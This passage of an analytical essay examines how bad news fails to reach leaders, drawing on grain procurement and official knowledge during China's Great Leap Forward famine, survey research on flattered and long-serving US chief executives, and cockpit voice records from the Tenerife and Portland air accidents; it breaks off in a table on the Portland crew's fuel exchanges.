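In 1954 and 1956, Beijing still controlled both how much grain was taken from the provinces and how much was sold back, and it left more grain in provinces that had lost their crops. In 1959 and 1960, it took no less from the worst-hit provinces than from the others. Provincial officials were selling back more grain where the losses were greater, which is hard to explain unless they knew about the losses. Beijing's transfers began to favor the provinces with worse famine only in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 14 million people had died in the previous two years.

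The evidence about provincial officials in 1959 is strong for lost output, birth numbers and child deaths. It is only marginal for official death rates, where it disappears once Fan and colleagues account for how radical each province's politics were. For 1960, official death rates do show a clear response.

By the measures based on deaths, the provinces that suffered most in 1959 sent out more grain than usual. This could mean that Beijing didn't know where people were starving, or that people starved there because Beijing took the grain.

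*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* is still a preliminary draft, dated May 2016. Princeton issued it as a working paper that year, and it does not appear to have been published in a journal. It contains some errors, such as two different figures for the rise in grain procurement in 1959 (10 and 14.5 per cent) and the wrong month for the Lushan meeting. These errors do not affect the main results, but nobody seems to have replicated those results.

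### Rigid quotas and ambitious officials

The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared explain the famine without relying on false grain reports. In the famine years, and only then, more people died in the regions that grew more food per head. The economists argue that this happened because the state fixed quotas in advance, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest failed.

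Suppose, for example, that people need 165 kilograms of grain a year and the state plans to leave them 200. One region expects to grow 400 kilograms per person, so the state sets its quota at 200. Another expects 250, so its quota is 50. Both harvests then fall 10 per cent short of expectations. The richer region grows 360 kilograms per person and keeps 160, which is too little to live on. The poorer one grows 225 and keeps 175. If the two have equal populations, they keep an average of 167.5 kilograms per person, which would be enough for everyone if shared equally.

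This mechanism probably explains much of the geographic pattern of deaths. Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were not always so rigid. From 1954 to 1962, provinces whose output fell gave up less grain in every year except 1959 and 1960. They conclude that Beijing failed to adjust the quotas in those two years because it did not know about the losses. The two accounts fit together, since inflated reports both raised the quotas and hid the need to cut them. Rigid quotas alone would not explain why Mao wanted less land planted with grain.

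Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, point to ambition. Provincial leaders on the Party's Central Committee were either full members or lower-ranking alternates. For full members, the next step up was the Politburo, a tiny group of mostly revolutionary veterans that was very hard for others to enter (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). Alternates could still hope to become full members, so they had more to gain by impressing Mao. Kung and Chen found that the excess procurement ratio was about 3 per cent higher in provinces under alternates than in provinces under full members.

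In 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, which had published that finding, warned that errors in the paper may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared only alternates and full members who ranked close to the dividing line, and also found a difference in grain procurement. Ambition remains a plausible motive, but the evidence for fear, from He and Wu's county records, is stronger.

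### Did Beijing not know, or not want to know?

The revealed-knowledge test assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known. A leader who knew and chose not to help would have produced the same figures. Fan and colleagues defend the assumption by citing Beijing's response to the floods of 1954 and 1956, the Party's dependence on peasant support, and the change of policy in 1961. But nobody was to blame for the floods, whereas admitting to a famine in 1959 would have discredited Mao's own campaign. His willingness to help after the floods is therefore weak evidence that he would have helped if he had known about the famine.

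Documents show that Beijing did receive warnings. In April 1958 the Central Committee's office circulated a summary of telephone reports describing hunger in 16 provinces and regions, with 1.3 million people lacking food in Anhui. That autumn Mao read about the deaths in Yunnan, called it "a good report" and trusted that the province had learned its lesson. In the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. In March he had also told a Party conference that it was "better to let half the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Bernstein reads this as hyperbole because Mao did not accept mass death on other occasions, but some scholars take it literally.

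Historians who have read the documents disagree about what Mao knew and what he did with that knowledge. Zhou Xun concludes that the leadership knew the extent of the suffering and carried on, believing that deaths were necessary. In *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Bernstein argues that Mao "wilfully ignored" what he had already learned. In late 1958 Mao had recognized that the pressure on "rightists" was a major reason why officials sacrificed peasants' welfare for production. After Lushan he applied that pressure again, more harshly. In the spring of 1960 he voiced some concern about deaths but did not do enough to stop them.

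The transfer figures can't show which of these accounts is right, but together with the documents they rule out the simplest one, that Beijing had no idea people were starving. It is much less clear whether Mao grasped the scale of the famine between the Lushan meeting and October 1960. A few local officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find solutions themselves, and some months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had grown worse. Mao may well have been ignorant of the scale, but if so, he was largely responsible, because he had punished the people who could have told him.

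In October 1960 Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people, 14 per cent of the population. Bernstein writes that it shocked him deeply. Mao then sent colleagues to investigate and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area in Hunan in early 1961 and discovered how false the reported yields had been. China imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain that year, up from 66,000 in 1960, and Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from 10.1 million to 2.1 million.

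## Flattered chief executives at 451 American companies

People who flatter the chief executive of an American company usually have less at stake, perhaps a board seat, than the Chinese officials who risked their careers and sometimes their freedom by reporting hunger during the Great Leap Forward. Because there are thousands of large companies, researchers can compare executives who receive a lot of flattery with those who receive little. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed chief executives and the people around them for *Set up for a Fall*. They found that flattered executives overrated themselves more and were slower to change strategy after poor results, even though they received as much bad news as the others.

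### Who answered the survey

Park and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,350 public US companies with more than $100 million in sales. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives, leaving out anyone who had held the post for less than a year, and 572 (42 per cent) replied. To be included in the analysis, an executive had to stay for at least three more years, and at least two of the company's outside directors (board members who are not employees) had to answer questions about the executive's departure. This left 451 executives.

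The researchers also wrote to 7,683 people who might have flattered these executives, and 3,135 replied. Some were outside directors who sat on a board with the executive. Others were senior managers, at the same company or elsewhere, who had been in contact with the executive in the previous year. Subordinates were only a small part of the group, although the Kellogg School of Management (2012), where Stern taught, described the respondents as people who report to the chief executives. For most of the executives, the flattery came mainly from people at other firms.

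Many chief executives sit on other companies' boards and recommend new directors. Earlier surveys by Westphal and Stern had found that flattery made such a recommendation more likely. The flatterers therefore hoped for a favour, unlike the worker in Prendergast's model, who depends on the boss for his pay.

### How the survey measured flattery and overconfidence

The managers and directors answered six questions about how many times in the past twelve months they had praised or agreed with the executive beyond what they believed. On average, they reported exaggerating the executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.64 times and agreeing with a strategic view they did not fully share 3.31 times. Flattery and opinion conformity were so closely correlated that Park and colleagues combined them into a single score. In an interview before the survey, one manager recalled praising a chief executive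 for leading a company through a rough patch. The manager "didn't mention" that industry conditions had improved at the same time and might have explained the recovery.

People may not admit to flattery, so the researchers also asked the executives how often each person had complimented or agreed with them. The two sets of answers matched closely, with an average agreement score of 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is surprising because both people were recalling casual remarks from over a year. It is also odd because the executives were counting all compliments, while the flatterers were counting only exaggerated ones. If both counts are right, the flatterers exaggerated nearly every compliment.

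To measure overconfidence, Park and colleagues asked each executive to compare their strategic judgment and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a six-step scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". The managers and directors rated the executive on the same scale. An executive's overconfidence score was their own rating minus the average rating from the managers and directors.

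When the two ratings differ, the executive could be the one who is right. But the managers and directors rated executives who received more flattery about the same as the others (a correlation of −0.03). The link between flattery and overconfidence therefore comes from the flattered executives rating themselves higher.

The researchers used company accounts to measure changes in strategy. They recorded how five ratios shifted over the two years after the survey: advertising, research and overheads as shares of sales, the net value of plant and equipment as a share of its original cost, and debt relative to equity. Their score also included any change in how widely the company spread its sales across product markets. It shows how much a company's strategy changed, but not whether the change was wise.

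### From status to dismissal

Park and colleagues expected high-status executives to attract more flattery because their favour is worth more. They measured status by seats on corporate and non-profit boards, degrees from elite universities, membership of exclusive clubs, and the stock ratings of the companies where the executive was an outside director. They predicted that flattery would make executives overconfident, and that overconfident executives would blame poor results on the economy or on subordinates and keep the same strategy. If the results stayed poor, they expected the board to eventually dismiss the executive.

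The table gives a correlation and a t statistic for each link. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two things go together. The t statistic is an estimate from a model of the whole chain, divided by that estimate's standard error. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if its t is above about 2 or below about −2.

| Link | Correlation | t statistic |
|---|---|---|
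| Executive's status and flattery received | 0.31 | 5.2 |
| Flattery and overconfidence | 0.24 | 9.5 |
| Overconfidence and change of strategy | −0.26 | −4.4 |
| Change of strategy and later performance | not published | 4.9 |
| Poor later performance and dismissal | not published | 5.6 |

Two other findings fit the theory. High-status executives received especially heavy flattery when the people around them had low status (t = 7.9). Companies that performed poorly generally changed their strategy more than others, but overconfident executives responded less to poor performance (t = −9.0).

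All the published correlations are modest. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence is 0.24, which means flattery accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in overconfidence. A correlation of that size among 451 people normally gives a t statistic of about 5.2, but the reported one is higher, and Park and colleagues do not explain the difference. The link is significant either way, but the correlation is the safer measure of its size.

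The correlations also raise doubt about the role of overconfidence. Flattery's correlation with strategic change is −0.29. If flattery worked only by making executives overconfident, the expected correlation would be about −0.06, the product of flattery's correlation with overconfidence (0.24) and overconfidence's correlation with strategic change (−0.26). Overconfidence therefore explains only about a fifth of the connection across the whole sample. It may explain more at companies with poor results, which the theory is about, and an imprecise measure of overconfidence would make its role look too small. But flattery might also make executives more attached to a strategy without raising their opinion of themselves, or executives already attached to a strategy might attract more agreement.

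The evidence is weakest for the chain as a whole. The estimated effect of flattery on later performance, through all the intermediate steps, has a t-statistic of −2.7, and the effect on dismissal has a t-statistic of 2.2. For the effects they predicted, Park and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in only one direction and halve the p-value. The effect on dismissal would still be significant under the stricter two-tailed test, with a p-value of about 0.025.

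The Kellogg School reported "a strong correlation between flattery and poor performance", but the paper gives no correlation between flattery and performance at the end of the chain. The correlations between flattery and three earlier measurements of performance are 0.06, −0.03 and −0.17.

### Where the 64 per cent figure comes from

In 2013 the Harvard Business Review's Daily Stat, as quoted in Social Science Space's *Flattery* (2013), said that a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raises a chief executive's likelihood of being fired by 64 per cent. The figure comes from a supplementary analysis that Park and colleagues describe in their discussion section. It applies only to companies whose performance is at least one standard deviation below the mean, about a sixth of companies if performance follows a bell curve. Henretty (2012), in *Mirror, mirror*, an interview with Stern for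 the Kellogg School, kept this condition but wrote "up to 64 percent".

The 64 per cent figure is a relative increase, and the paper does not give the starting rate or how many executives boards dismissed. An increase of that size would, for example, raise dismissals at struggling companies from 5 in 100 executives to about 8, or from 20 in 100 to about 33.

The figure also covers only the effect that passes along the chain. High-status executives received more flattery, and their status protected them from dismissal, although less so when performance was poor. Flattered executives as a group may therefore have been no more likely than others to lose their jobs. The analysis excludes everyone who left within three years of the survey, including anyone dismissed in that time. By the paper's timetable, the flattery took place in 2000 and the dismissals in about 2006 and 2007, so other causes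 had years to intervene.

### Flattered executives received as much bad news

If flatterers also hid problems, executives might keep a failing strategy because they did not know it was failing. To test this, Park and colleagues asked the executives how many times in the past twelve months these same managers and directors had given them positive, negative or neutral information about the company's performance, how well its strategy was being carried out, and what investors and others thought of its leadership. They also asked about competitive threats and industry conditions. The managers and directors answered matching questions, and their answers largely agreed with the executives'.

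Flattery had no significant correlation with the amount of any type of negative information, or with the amount of positive or neutral information. The paper does not report these correlations, but they must all be close to zero, because with 451 executives any correlation beyond about 0.09 in either direction would have been significant. The link between flattery and keeping the strategy remained strong when the researchers accounted for the amount of information.

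Like Saddam Hussein after Hamdani's warning, the flattered executives received the bad news and did not act on it. Flattery may therefore harm a leader's decisions even when the leader has the facts.

A count of bad news does not measure how frankly people delivered it. A director who mentions falling sales has passed on negative information whether they blame the economy or the strategy. Opinion conformity also, by definition, withholds a person's real opinion, so an executive may learn that sales are down without learning that the director doubts the plan for reviving them.

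Many of these respondents also worked elsewhere and may have known little about problems inside the company. Park and colleagues do not report the same test for subordinates alone, who have more to hide and more to lose. The result is therefore good evidence about flattery among business leaders but weak evidence about reports passed up a chain of command.

### Other explanations and later research

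The study is observational, so something other than flattery could explain the pattern. The results held when Park and colleagues controlled for narcissism and, for 313 executives, for overconfidence measured a year earlier. High-status executives did not seek out lower-status company more than others did, which makes it less likely that they surrounded themselves with flatterers. Executives who are firmly and openly committed to a strategy may also attract agreement and be slow to change course, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Controlling for earlier overconfidence would not remove it, because such commitment is different from a high opinion of one's own ability.

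Executives with higher status received more flattery than those with lower status, but the study did not follow individual executives to see whether flattery increased as they gained influence. Longer-serving executives received only slightly more flattery (a correlation of 0.09).

Like flattered executives, those with more positive press coverage changed strategy less, but this link disappeared once Park and colleagues took flattery into account. They suggest that chief executives respect the opinions of other business leaders more than those of journalists. *Can the media breed CEO overconfidence?*, a study of 1,492 listed Chinese companies from 2010 to 2015, found more overconfidence among executives who received more media coverage, especially from state-controlled media. This does not contradict the American result, which concerns changes of strategy rather than overconfidence.

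Nobody seems to have repeated the 2001 survey or published a challenge to it. Much of the related evidence comes from surveys that Westphal also worked on. A separate team, Rogers, Sezer and Klein, ran thirteen studies with 4,612 participants for *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023) and made all their data public. They found that people who see a leader grant favours to a flatterer often think the leader naive and less competent. This is another way flattery can harm its recipient, but the studies did not test whether flattery changes a leader's decisions.

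Stern advises executives not to take advice only from people who depend on them, though he told Henretty that this was not part of the research. He gave the example of American presidents consulting former presidents, who have the experience and do not need the current president's favour. The survey offers some indirect support. Executives who more often sought strategic advice from people who were not their friends tended to change strategy more (a correlation of 0.20), although someone who is not a friend may still want something from the executive, such as a board seat.

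### Flatterers who criticise the executive to journalists

Some managers who praise their chief executive to their face criticise them elsewhere. *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife* (Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, 2017) surveyed journalists, as well as chief executives and senior managers at large and mid-sized US companies. Quartz reports that the survey covered 3,895 relationships between chief executives and managers over three years. Managers who flattered their chief executive more also resented them more, and the more resentful managers made more negative comments to journalists.

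In an article for the LSE Business Review, Keeves and colleagues give three reasons why flattery might breed resentment. Exaggerated praise involves some deceit, and most people like to think of themselves as sincere. Flattery is also an act of submission that acknowledges dependence on the boss. And people want to succeed through talent and hard work, but flattering the boss suggests that they need something else. Managers then blame the executive for their own flattery, which makes them think less of themselves.

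According to Quartz, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery went with a rise in resentment of 1.5 to 2 points on a five-point scale, and this rise nearly doubled a manager's criticism of the executive. The first figure is hard to believe. If managers' answers had been spread evenly over the five points, their standard deviation would have been about 1.4, so even a perfect correlation would have produced a rise of only 1.4 points. Quartz may have misreported the figure, or the figure may describe an extreme case.

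INSEAD Knowledge's *The Dark Side of Flattery*, by the editor of the journal that published the study, reports that the link between flattery and resentment was weaker when the manager and chief executive were friends or had similar demographic backgrounds, when the manager's own subordinates flattered the manager, and when the company was doing well. The link was stronger when a white male manager flattered a chief executive who was a woman or belonged to a racial minority. Managers who only watched their colleagues flatter the executive also tended to become resentful.

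Executives usually don't learn who criticized them to the press, because journalists protect their sources. Some of the criticism is mild, such as faint praise or a remark that reflects badly on the executive only indirectly, but every kind the researchers counted was associated with more negative press coverage afterwards. The executive may read the coverage and still believe that the management team is loyal. According to LSE's article, such an executive may be surprised one day when the same managers call for a replacement.

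INSEAD Knowledge suggests that something similar happened to Albert Dunlap, the chief executive of Sunbeam, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued for accounting fraud in 2001. Dunlap had a reputation for intimidating managers, who may have thought it safest to flatter him. They were quick to help the investigators, perhaps out of resentment, but they could equally have wanted to protect themselves or report a fraud.

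Managers' private criticism is not an independent check on an executive either, because the managers depend on the executive. Resentment can distort their criticism just as the wish for favour distorts their praise, so a board that hears both cannot assume that the truth lies halfway between them.

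## Long-serving chief executives and the narrowing of what they hear

Park and colleagues measured flattery in a single year, but other researchers have compared executives early and late in their tenure. Many start from *The seasons of a CEO's tenure* (1991), in which Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi argue that executives learn quickly at first and later lose touch, so companies do best around the middle of an executive's tenure. Later studies often find a decline, but they disagree about when it begins, and few measured what the executives heard.

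### The five seasons

Hambrick and Fukutomi built on a 1972 study of college basketball coaches, whose teams improved for an average of 13 years and then got worse. *Performance over the CEO Lifecycle* (Wulf, Stubner and colleagues, 2010) describes the five seasons of a chief executive's tenure.

1. Response to mandate: the new executive tries to meet the board's expectations and prove that it chose well.
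2. Experimentation: the executive tries out different ways of running the company and learns intensively.
3. Selection of an enduring theme: the executive settles on one set of beliefs about how to run it.
4. Convergence: smaller steps reinforce the chosen course.
5. Dysfunction: the executive is now very powerful but has lost enthusiasm, and spends more time on ceremony.

Over a long tenure, executives learn more about the job and become more committed to their chosen beliefs. Their information comes from fewer sources, and more of it is filtered. Their interest in the job also fades, but Hambrick and Fukutomi, quoted in Roberto (2023), write that such executives "may show few signs of this malaise" because they are practised at keeping up appearances.

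Performance rises and then falls because each year of learning adds less than the one before, while outdated beliefs do more harm each year. Suppose learning adds 11 points to performance in the first year, 10 in the second and so on, while outdated beliefs subtract 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second and so on. The gain and the loss are equal in year 6, and performance falls after that. If the industry changes twice as fast, so that the losses are 2, 4, 6 and so on, the gain and the loss are equal in year 4. The theory therefore predicts that performance peaks earlier in fast-changing industries.

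### When performance starts to fall

Miller (1991), in *Stale in the Saddle*, found that a company's strategy and structure were less likely to suit its environment under a long-serving chief executive, especially in uncertain industries and where a few owners held much of the company. Companies with a poorer fit also had worse financial results.

Henderson, Miller and Hambrick later ran a sharper test in *How quickly do CEOs become obsolete?* (2006). They followed 98 chief executives in the branded foods industry, which is fairly stable, and 228 in the computer industry, which changes fast. In foods, performance improved steadily with tenure and fell only among the few executives who served more than 10 to 15 years. In computers, performance was best when executives started and declined from then on.

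The result for computers supports the prediction about fast-changing industries, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that narrowing feedback causes the decline, because the decline starts at once and a circle of flatterers takes time to form. Henderson and colleagues propose that executives arrive with beliefs that change little while the industry changes. Guay, Taylor and Xiao (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, make a similar point about executives whom boards dismiss after earlier success. The business may have changed so that it now needs skills these executives never had, in which case they could do badly even with accurate feedback.

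Luo, Kanuri and Andrews (2013), in *How does CEO tenure matter?*, studied 365 US companies' relations with employees and customers between 2000 and 2010. Relations with employees grew steadily stronger the longer a chief executive served. Relations with customers strengthened at first and then weakened. Both patterns were more pronounced in uncertain industries. According to the Fox School of Business, where two of the researchers worked, the best length of tenure was 4.8 years, while chief executives served 7.6 years on average.

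*CEO Tenure and Firm Value*, by Limbach, Brochet and colleagues, puts the peak much later. It covers large, mid-sized and small US companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1992 to 2017, and compares each company's market value with the cost of its assets, including intangible ones such as research. This measure rose with tenure for about 14 years and then fell. Roberto notes that the fall began around year 11 in fast-changing industries, while in stable ones value only levelled off. Executives the researchers classed as adaptable kept adding value for 25 to 30 per cent longer than the others.

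Estimates of the peak run from the first year to the fourteenth, so no single limit on tenure would suit every company, and neither research team recommends one. Some studies find no peak at all. In *CEO tenure*, a review of the field, Darouichi, Kunisch and colleagues (2021) call the evidence inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. They suggest this is partly because researchers have used tenure to stand for several things, including skill, rigidity and power.

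### Successful executives stay longer

Boards tend to dismiss executives who do badly, so those still in office after 15 years are not a fair sample of those who started. Suppose 100 people take over similar companies, and half of them score 110 on performance while the other half score 90. If boards dismiss half of the weaker group within five years, the average among those who remain rises from 100 to about 103, although nobody has improved.

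*A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Chief Executive Officer Tenure* combined 385 studies and found a positive overall relationship between tenure and financial performance. This apparent benefit of experience could arise partly because boards keep executives who suit the company. Olson (2015), in *CEO-Firm Match Quality and Firm Performance*, compared executives still in office at a given time and found higher stock returns at the companies of those who would go on to serve longer. Olson concludes that boards are keeping well-matched executives, and that the results do not fit theories in which long-serving executives entrench themselves at shareholders' expense.

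Dismissals are also spread unevenly over time. *Nonfamily CEOs Are Most Vulnerable in the Middle Stage of Their Tenure*, by Shen and Gu, describes 2024 research on family businesses, where owners held executives from outside the family most accountable for poor results when those executives were in mid-tenure. An executive who gets through that stage may face less pressure afterwards.

Wulf and colleagues tried to deal with the problem by separating short and long tenures among 174 chief executives at 83 large German companies between 1990 and 2007. Those who served less than five years made rapid gains, then declined sharply. Those who served more than six improved slowly, then strongly, and declined later, with better results overall. But how long an executive lasts depends partly on results. If a bad year leads to a dismissal, a short-serving executive's record will tend to end with a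 decline, whatever caused it.

Sudden deaths offer a better test, because they remove executives for reasons unrelated to the company's results. Limbach and colleagues examined how share prices reacted to unexpected deaths of chief executives between 1950 and 2017. Relative to what the market would predict, prices fell when the executive had served only a short time and rose when the executive had served a long time. Long-serving executives should be better than average, because weaker ones tend to be replaced sooner, yet investors welcomed their replacement. This is good evidence that an executive's value to a company eventually declines. It does not show why, and investors may sometimes have been reacting to the prospect of a takeover that the executive had blocked.

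Most chief executives leave before the average peak that Limbach and colleagues found. Business Chief's *What Do Short CEO Tenures Mean for Businesses?* reports that chief executives who left in the first half of 2025, across more than 1,800 large listed companies, had served an average of 6.8 years, down from 7.7 a year earlier. The late decline therefore applies to a minority whom boards chose to keep or could not remove.

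### Do long-serving executives change their minds less?

Long-serving executives could lose touch because people tell them less, because they ask fewer people, or because they hear as much as before but change their views less in response. Only the first is degraded feedback of the kind seen in Saddam Hussein's rewritten air force report. The survey by Park and colleagues is relevant to all three because it recorded how long each of the 451 executives had served.

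| Measure | Correlation with time in office |
|---|---|
| Strategic advice sought from people who are not friends | −0.16 |
| Strategic advice sought from people with a different professional background | −0.17 |
| Change of strategy over the next two years | −0.15 |
| Flattery received | 0.09 |
| Overconfidence | 0.07 |

The clearest evidence that some executives adjust less to feedback comes from company earnings forecasts. Many companies publish profit forecasts, and months later the accounts show how wrong they were. A flatterer can excuse the error but cannot easily hide it. *Making the Same Mistake All Over Again* (Chen, Crossland and Luo, 2015) used these errors to test whether overconfident executives learn less from being wrong.

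In INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?*, Chen describes a study that followed the forecasts of more than 300 chief executives over 15 years. The researchers measured overconfidence by how the media portrayed executives, how successful they had recently been, and whether they held on to stock options that could already be sold at a profit. On each measure, companies with more overconfident executives took less notice of earlier errors, and their forecasts improved significantly less. The difference was larger for forecasts made long before the end of the financial year, when more could still happen and executives could more easily blame bad luck.

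Executives with little overconfidence were more likely than overconfident ones to stop publishing forecasts after a serious error. If the poorest forecasters in the less overconfident group dropped out, those who remained would look like better learners than the group as a whole. Still, a study from Vienna University of Economics and Business, described in CEO Monthly's *Toxic Confidence*, also found that overconfident executives reacted less to their companies' results, especially bad ones.

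None of this shows that staying in office makes executives overconfident. In the 451-company data, the correlation between overconfidence and tenure is 0.07 and not statistically significant. Some executives may already refuse to learn from errors when they take the job.

A study of 594 US chief executives gives more direct evidence on tenure. The longer they had served, the less their companies' performance affected their mindsets, according to The Executive Magazine's *Study of Business Leaders reveals How Performance & Tenure Reshape the CEO Mindset*. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy, one of the researchers, attributes this to executives demanding less of themselves and so feeling less pressure. The finding is about how executives think, and they may still change course when results are bad.

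Updating less with experience can also be rational. An executive who weighs every year's results equally gives the latest year half the weight in year two but only a fifteenth in year fifteen. This is sensible in a stable industry, where old results are still informative, but a mistake in a fast-changing one, where most of them describe a market that no longer exists. The habit would therefore do little harm in foods and a lot in computers, as Henderson and colleagues found.

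*Effects of an advancing tenure on CEO cognitive complexity* (2020), which Hambrick co-wrote, reports that executives' thinking becomes substantially more complex over their time in office, with no later downturn. This counts against a general mental decline, although a person can also use complex reasoning to defend an old strategy.

### Do they ask fewer people?

The average executive in the survey by Park and colleagues had served 8.3 years. In one year, these executives sought strategic advice an average of 5.1 times from people who were not friends and 7.0 times from people with a different professional background. The correlations imply that eight more years in office went with almost one fewer request of each kind, a drop of about 16 per cent for the first and 12 per cent for the second. The drop is small, but with 451 executives it is unlikely to be chance. The researchers excluded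 executives who left early, but these did not differ significantly from the rest on any survey measure, so the exclusion probably did not create the pattern.

Chief executives who seek such advice more also tend to change strategy more. A calculation from the published correlations suggests that the drop in advice-seeking accounts for about a quarter of the link between long tenure and keeping the same strategy.

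It is also unclear whether narrow advice leads executives to keep their strategy or whether settling on a strategy leads them to seek narrower advice. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a review of research on executives' advice-seeking, which found that companies change strategy more when their executives consult people who think differently from them. The review also found that executives prefer internal contacts in stable environments and when their strategy depends on efficiency. An executive who has settled on a strategy may therefore stop asking outsiders because their advice no longer seems useful. Long-serving executives may also have befriended more of the people they consult, which would reduce the advice they get from "non-friends" even if they kept asking the same people.

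Luo thinks that long-serving executives come to rely on employees for information and pay less attention to the market. This would explain why relations with customers weakened while relations with employees grew stronger. However, the study measured the strength of these relations, not where executives got their information, so customer relations could have weakened for another reason, such as the reluctance to take risks that Luo also mentions.

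### Do people tell them less?

The claim with the least evidence is that people tell long-serving executives less. Park and colleagues found a slight correlation between tenure and flattery, but it was not significant after they controlled for status and other factors (t = 1.57). They do not report whether long-serving executives received less bad news.

Boards are supposed to tell a chief executive unwelcome things, but Roberto suggests that they become too deferential after years of good results. In the 451-company data, boards scored lower on independence under longer-serving executives (a correlation of −0.21). But the score includes the share of directors who joined after the executive, and the directors' average tenure divided by the executive's. Both tend to make a board look less independent as the executive's tenure grows, even if the directors are no less frank.

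*Nonlinear effect of CEO tenure on stock price crash risk* is a large study of how executives conceal bad news from investors, using data on listed US companies from 2000 to 2022. Bad news that managers hold back may eventually come out all at once and make the share price collapse, so researchers treat the risk of a crash as a sign of hidden bad news. This risk rose with tenure up to a point and then fell, which suggests that executives hide less from investors late in their tenure. Perhaps they have less to fear by then, but their subordinates may still be just as afraid to bring them bad news.

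People who aren't afraid may also stop objecting. Wulf and colleagues summarize a theory by the organizational researcher Jeffrey Pfeffer that a long-serving executive's decisions and beliefs gradually become the company's normal way of doing things, and employees stop questioning them. If so, employees would be like the Iraqi militia commander who believed the official news, and a survey that counts exaggerated praise would not detect the problem.

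## Airline captains and co-pilots who did not speak up

Few studies of long-serving chief executives recorded what anyone told them. Airliners carry cockpit voice recorders, so after a crash investigators can often hear what the crew told the captain and how the captain answered. Co-pilots also differ from courtiers and managers because they will probably die with the captain if they keep quiet about a fatal error.

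The authority gradient in a cockpit is the difference in rank, experience and standing between the captain and the rest of the crew. When it is steep, junior crew hesitate to question the captain. The gradient can also be too shallow, or even reversed. In December 1990, a DC-9 taxied without clearance onto an active runway at Detroit, and a Boeing 727 taking off struck it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, attributed the collision partly to "a virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's pilots (*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, NTSB, 1994).

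### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977 a bomb closed the airport at Las Palmas in the Canary Islands, and many flights diverted to the neighbouring island of Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so controllers had departing aircraft taxi along the runway. A KLM Boeing 747 taxied to the far end and turned round to take off while a Pan American 747 was still taxiing up the runway towards it. Low cloud hid both aircraft from the tower and from each other.

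The KLM captain was the airline's chief flying instructor. His co-pilot had little experience of the 747, and the captain had certified him to fly it. The third crew member was a flight engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems.

The transcript in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a study of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, shows that the co-pilot spoke up once. As the engines began to gain power, he told the captain, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain replied that he knew that, and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly after take-off but does not permit them to take off. While the co-pilot was still reading it back, the captain released the brakes. The co-pilot did not object this time, and ended his message to the tower with "we're now at takeoff".

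The controller took this to mean that the KLM aircraft was in position and waiting, and told the crew to stand by. At the same moment the Pan American crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard a whistle over both. When investigators from three countries later listened to the tower's recording, hardly any of them realized from the co-pilot's words that the KLM aircraft was taking off.

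A few seconds later the controller asked the Pan American crew to report when they had left the runway, and they agreed. The KLM crew could hear this exchange. The flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain did not catch the question, so the engineer repeated it: "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes." Neither the engineer nor the co-pilot objected further, and about 13 seconds later the two aircraft collided. The accident killed 583 people, including everyone aboard the KLM flight.

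The engineer inferred correctly, but he put it as a question, which the captain could answer in two words. If the engineer had stated that Pan American had not yet reported clear, the captain would have had to dispute a fact. The engineer could also have called for the captain to stop, even without being certain.

The Spanish investigators, who could not interview the crew, were cautious about why they fell silent. In their report, printed in an edited translation in Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979), they wrote that the captain's great prestige had "perhaps" made it hard for the others to imagine such an error. They found nothing abnormal in the recording on this point, but thought the co-pilot might have assumed that this captain was always right. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), blamed the captain's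 own actions. The possible contributing factors listed there include worry about new Dutch limits on working hours, the weather, radio interference and ambiguous language, but not the captain's authority. The FAA writes, less cautiously, that the investigators believed the others had stopped questioning the captain because of his seniority.

The investigators also suggested a reason unrelated to deference for the captain's mistake. He had spent more than ten years as an instructor. In simulators the instructor often plays the controller and issues the take-off clearance, and some exercises have no clearance.

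### Portland, 1978

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people aboard was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump and the cockpit light that should have shown it was locked did not come on. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport. Ten people died, including the flight engineer.

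According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the aircraft began to circle with 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for 61 minutes. The fuel gauges were accurate. The next table quotes the crew from AVweb's *Close-Up*, which reprints the report. Nobody in the cockpit calculated the remaining flying time aloud, so the table gives it as the fuel divided by 220.

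| Time | What the junior crew said | Fuel, in pounds | Flying time left | What the captain did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:48 | First officer (co-pilot): "what's the fuel show now?" | 5,000 | 23 minutes | Answered "Five" |
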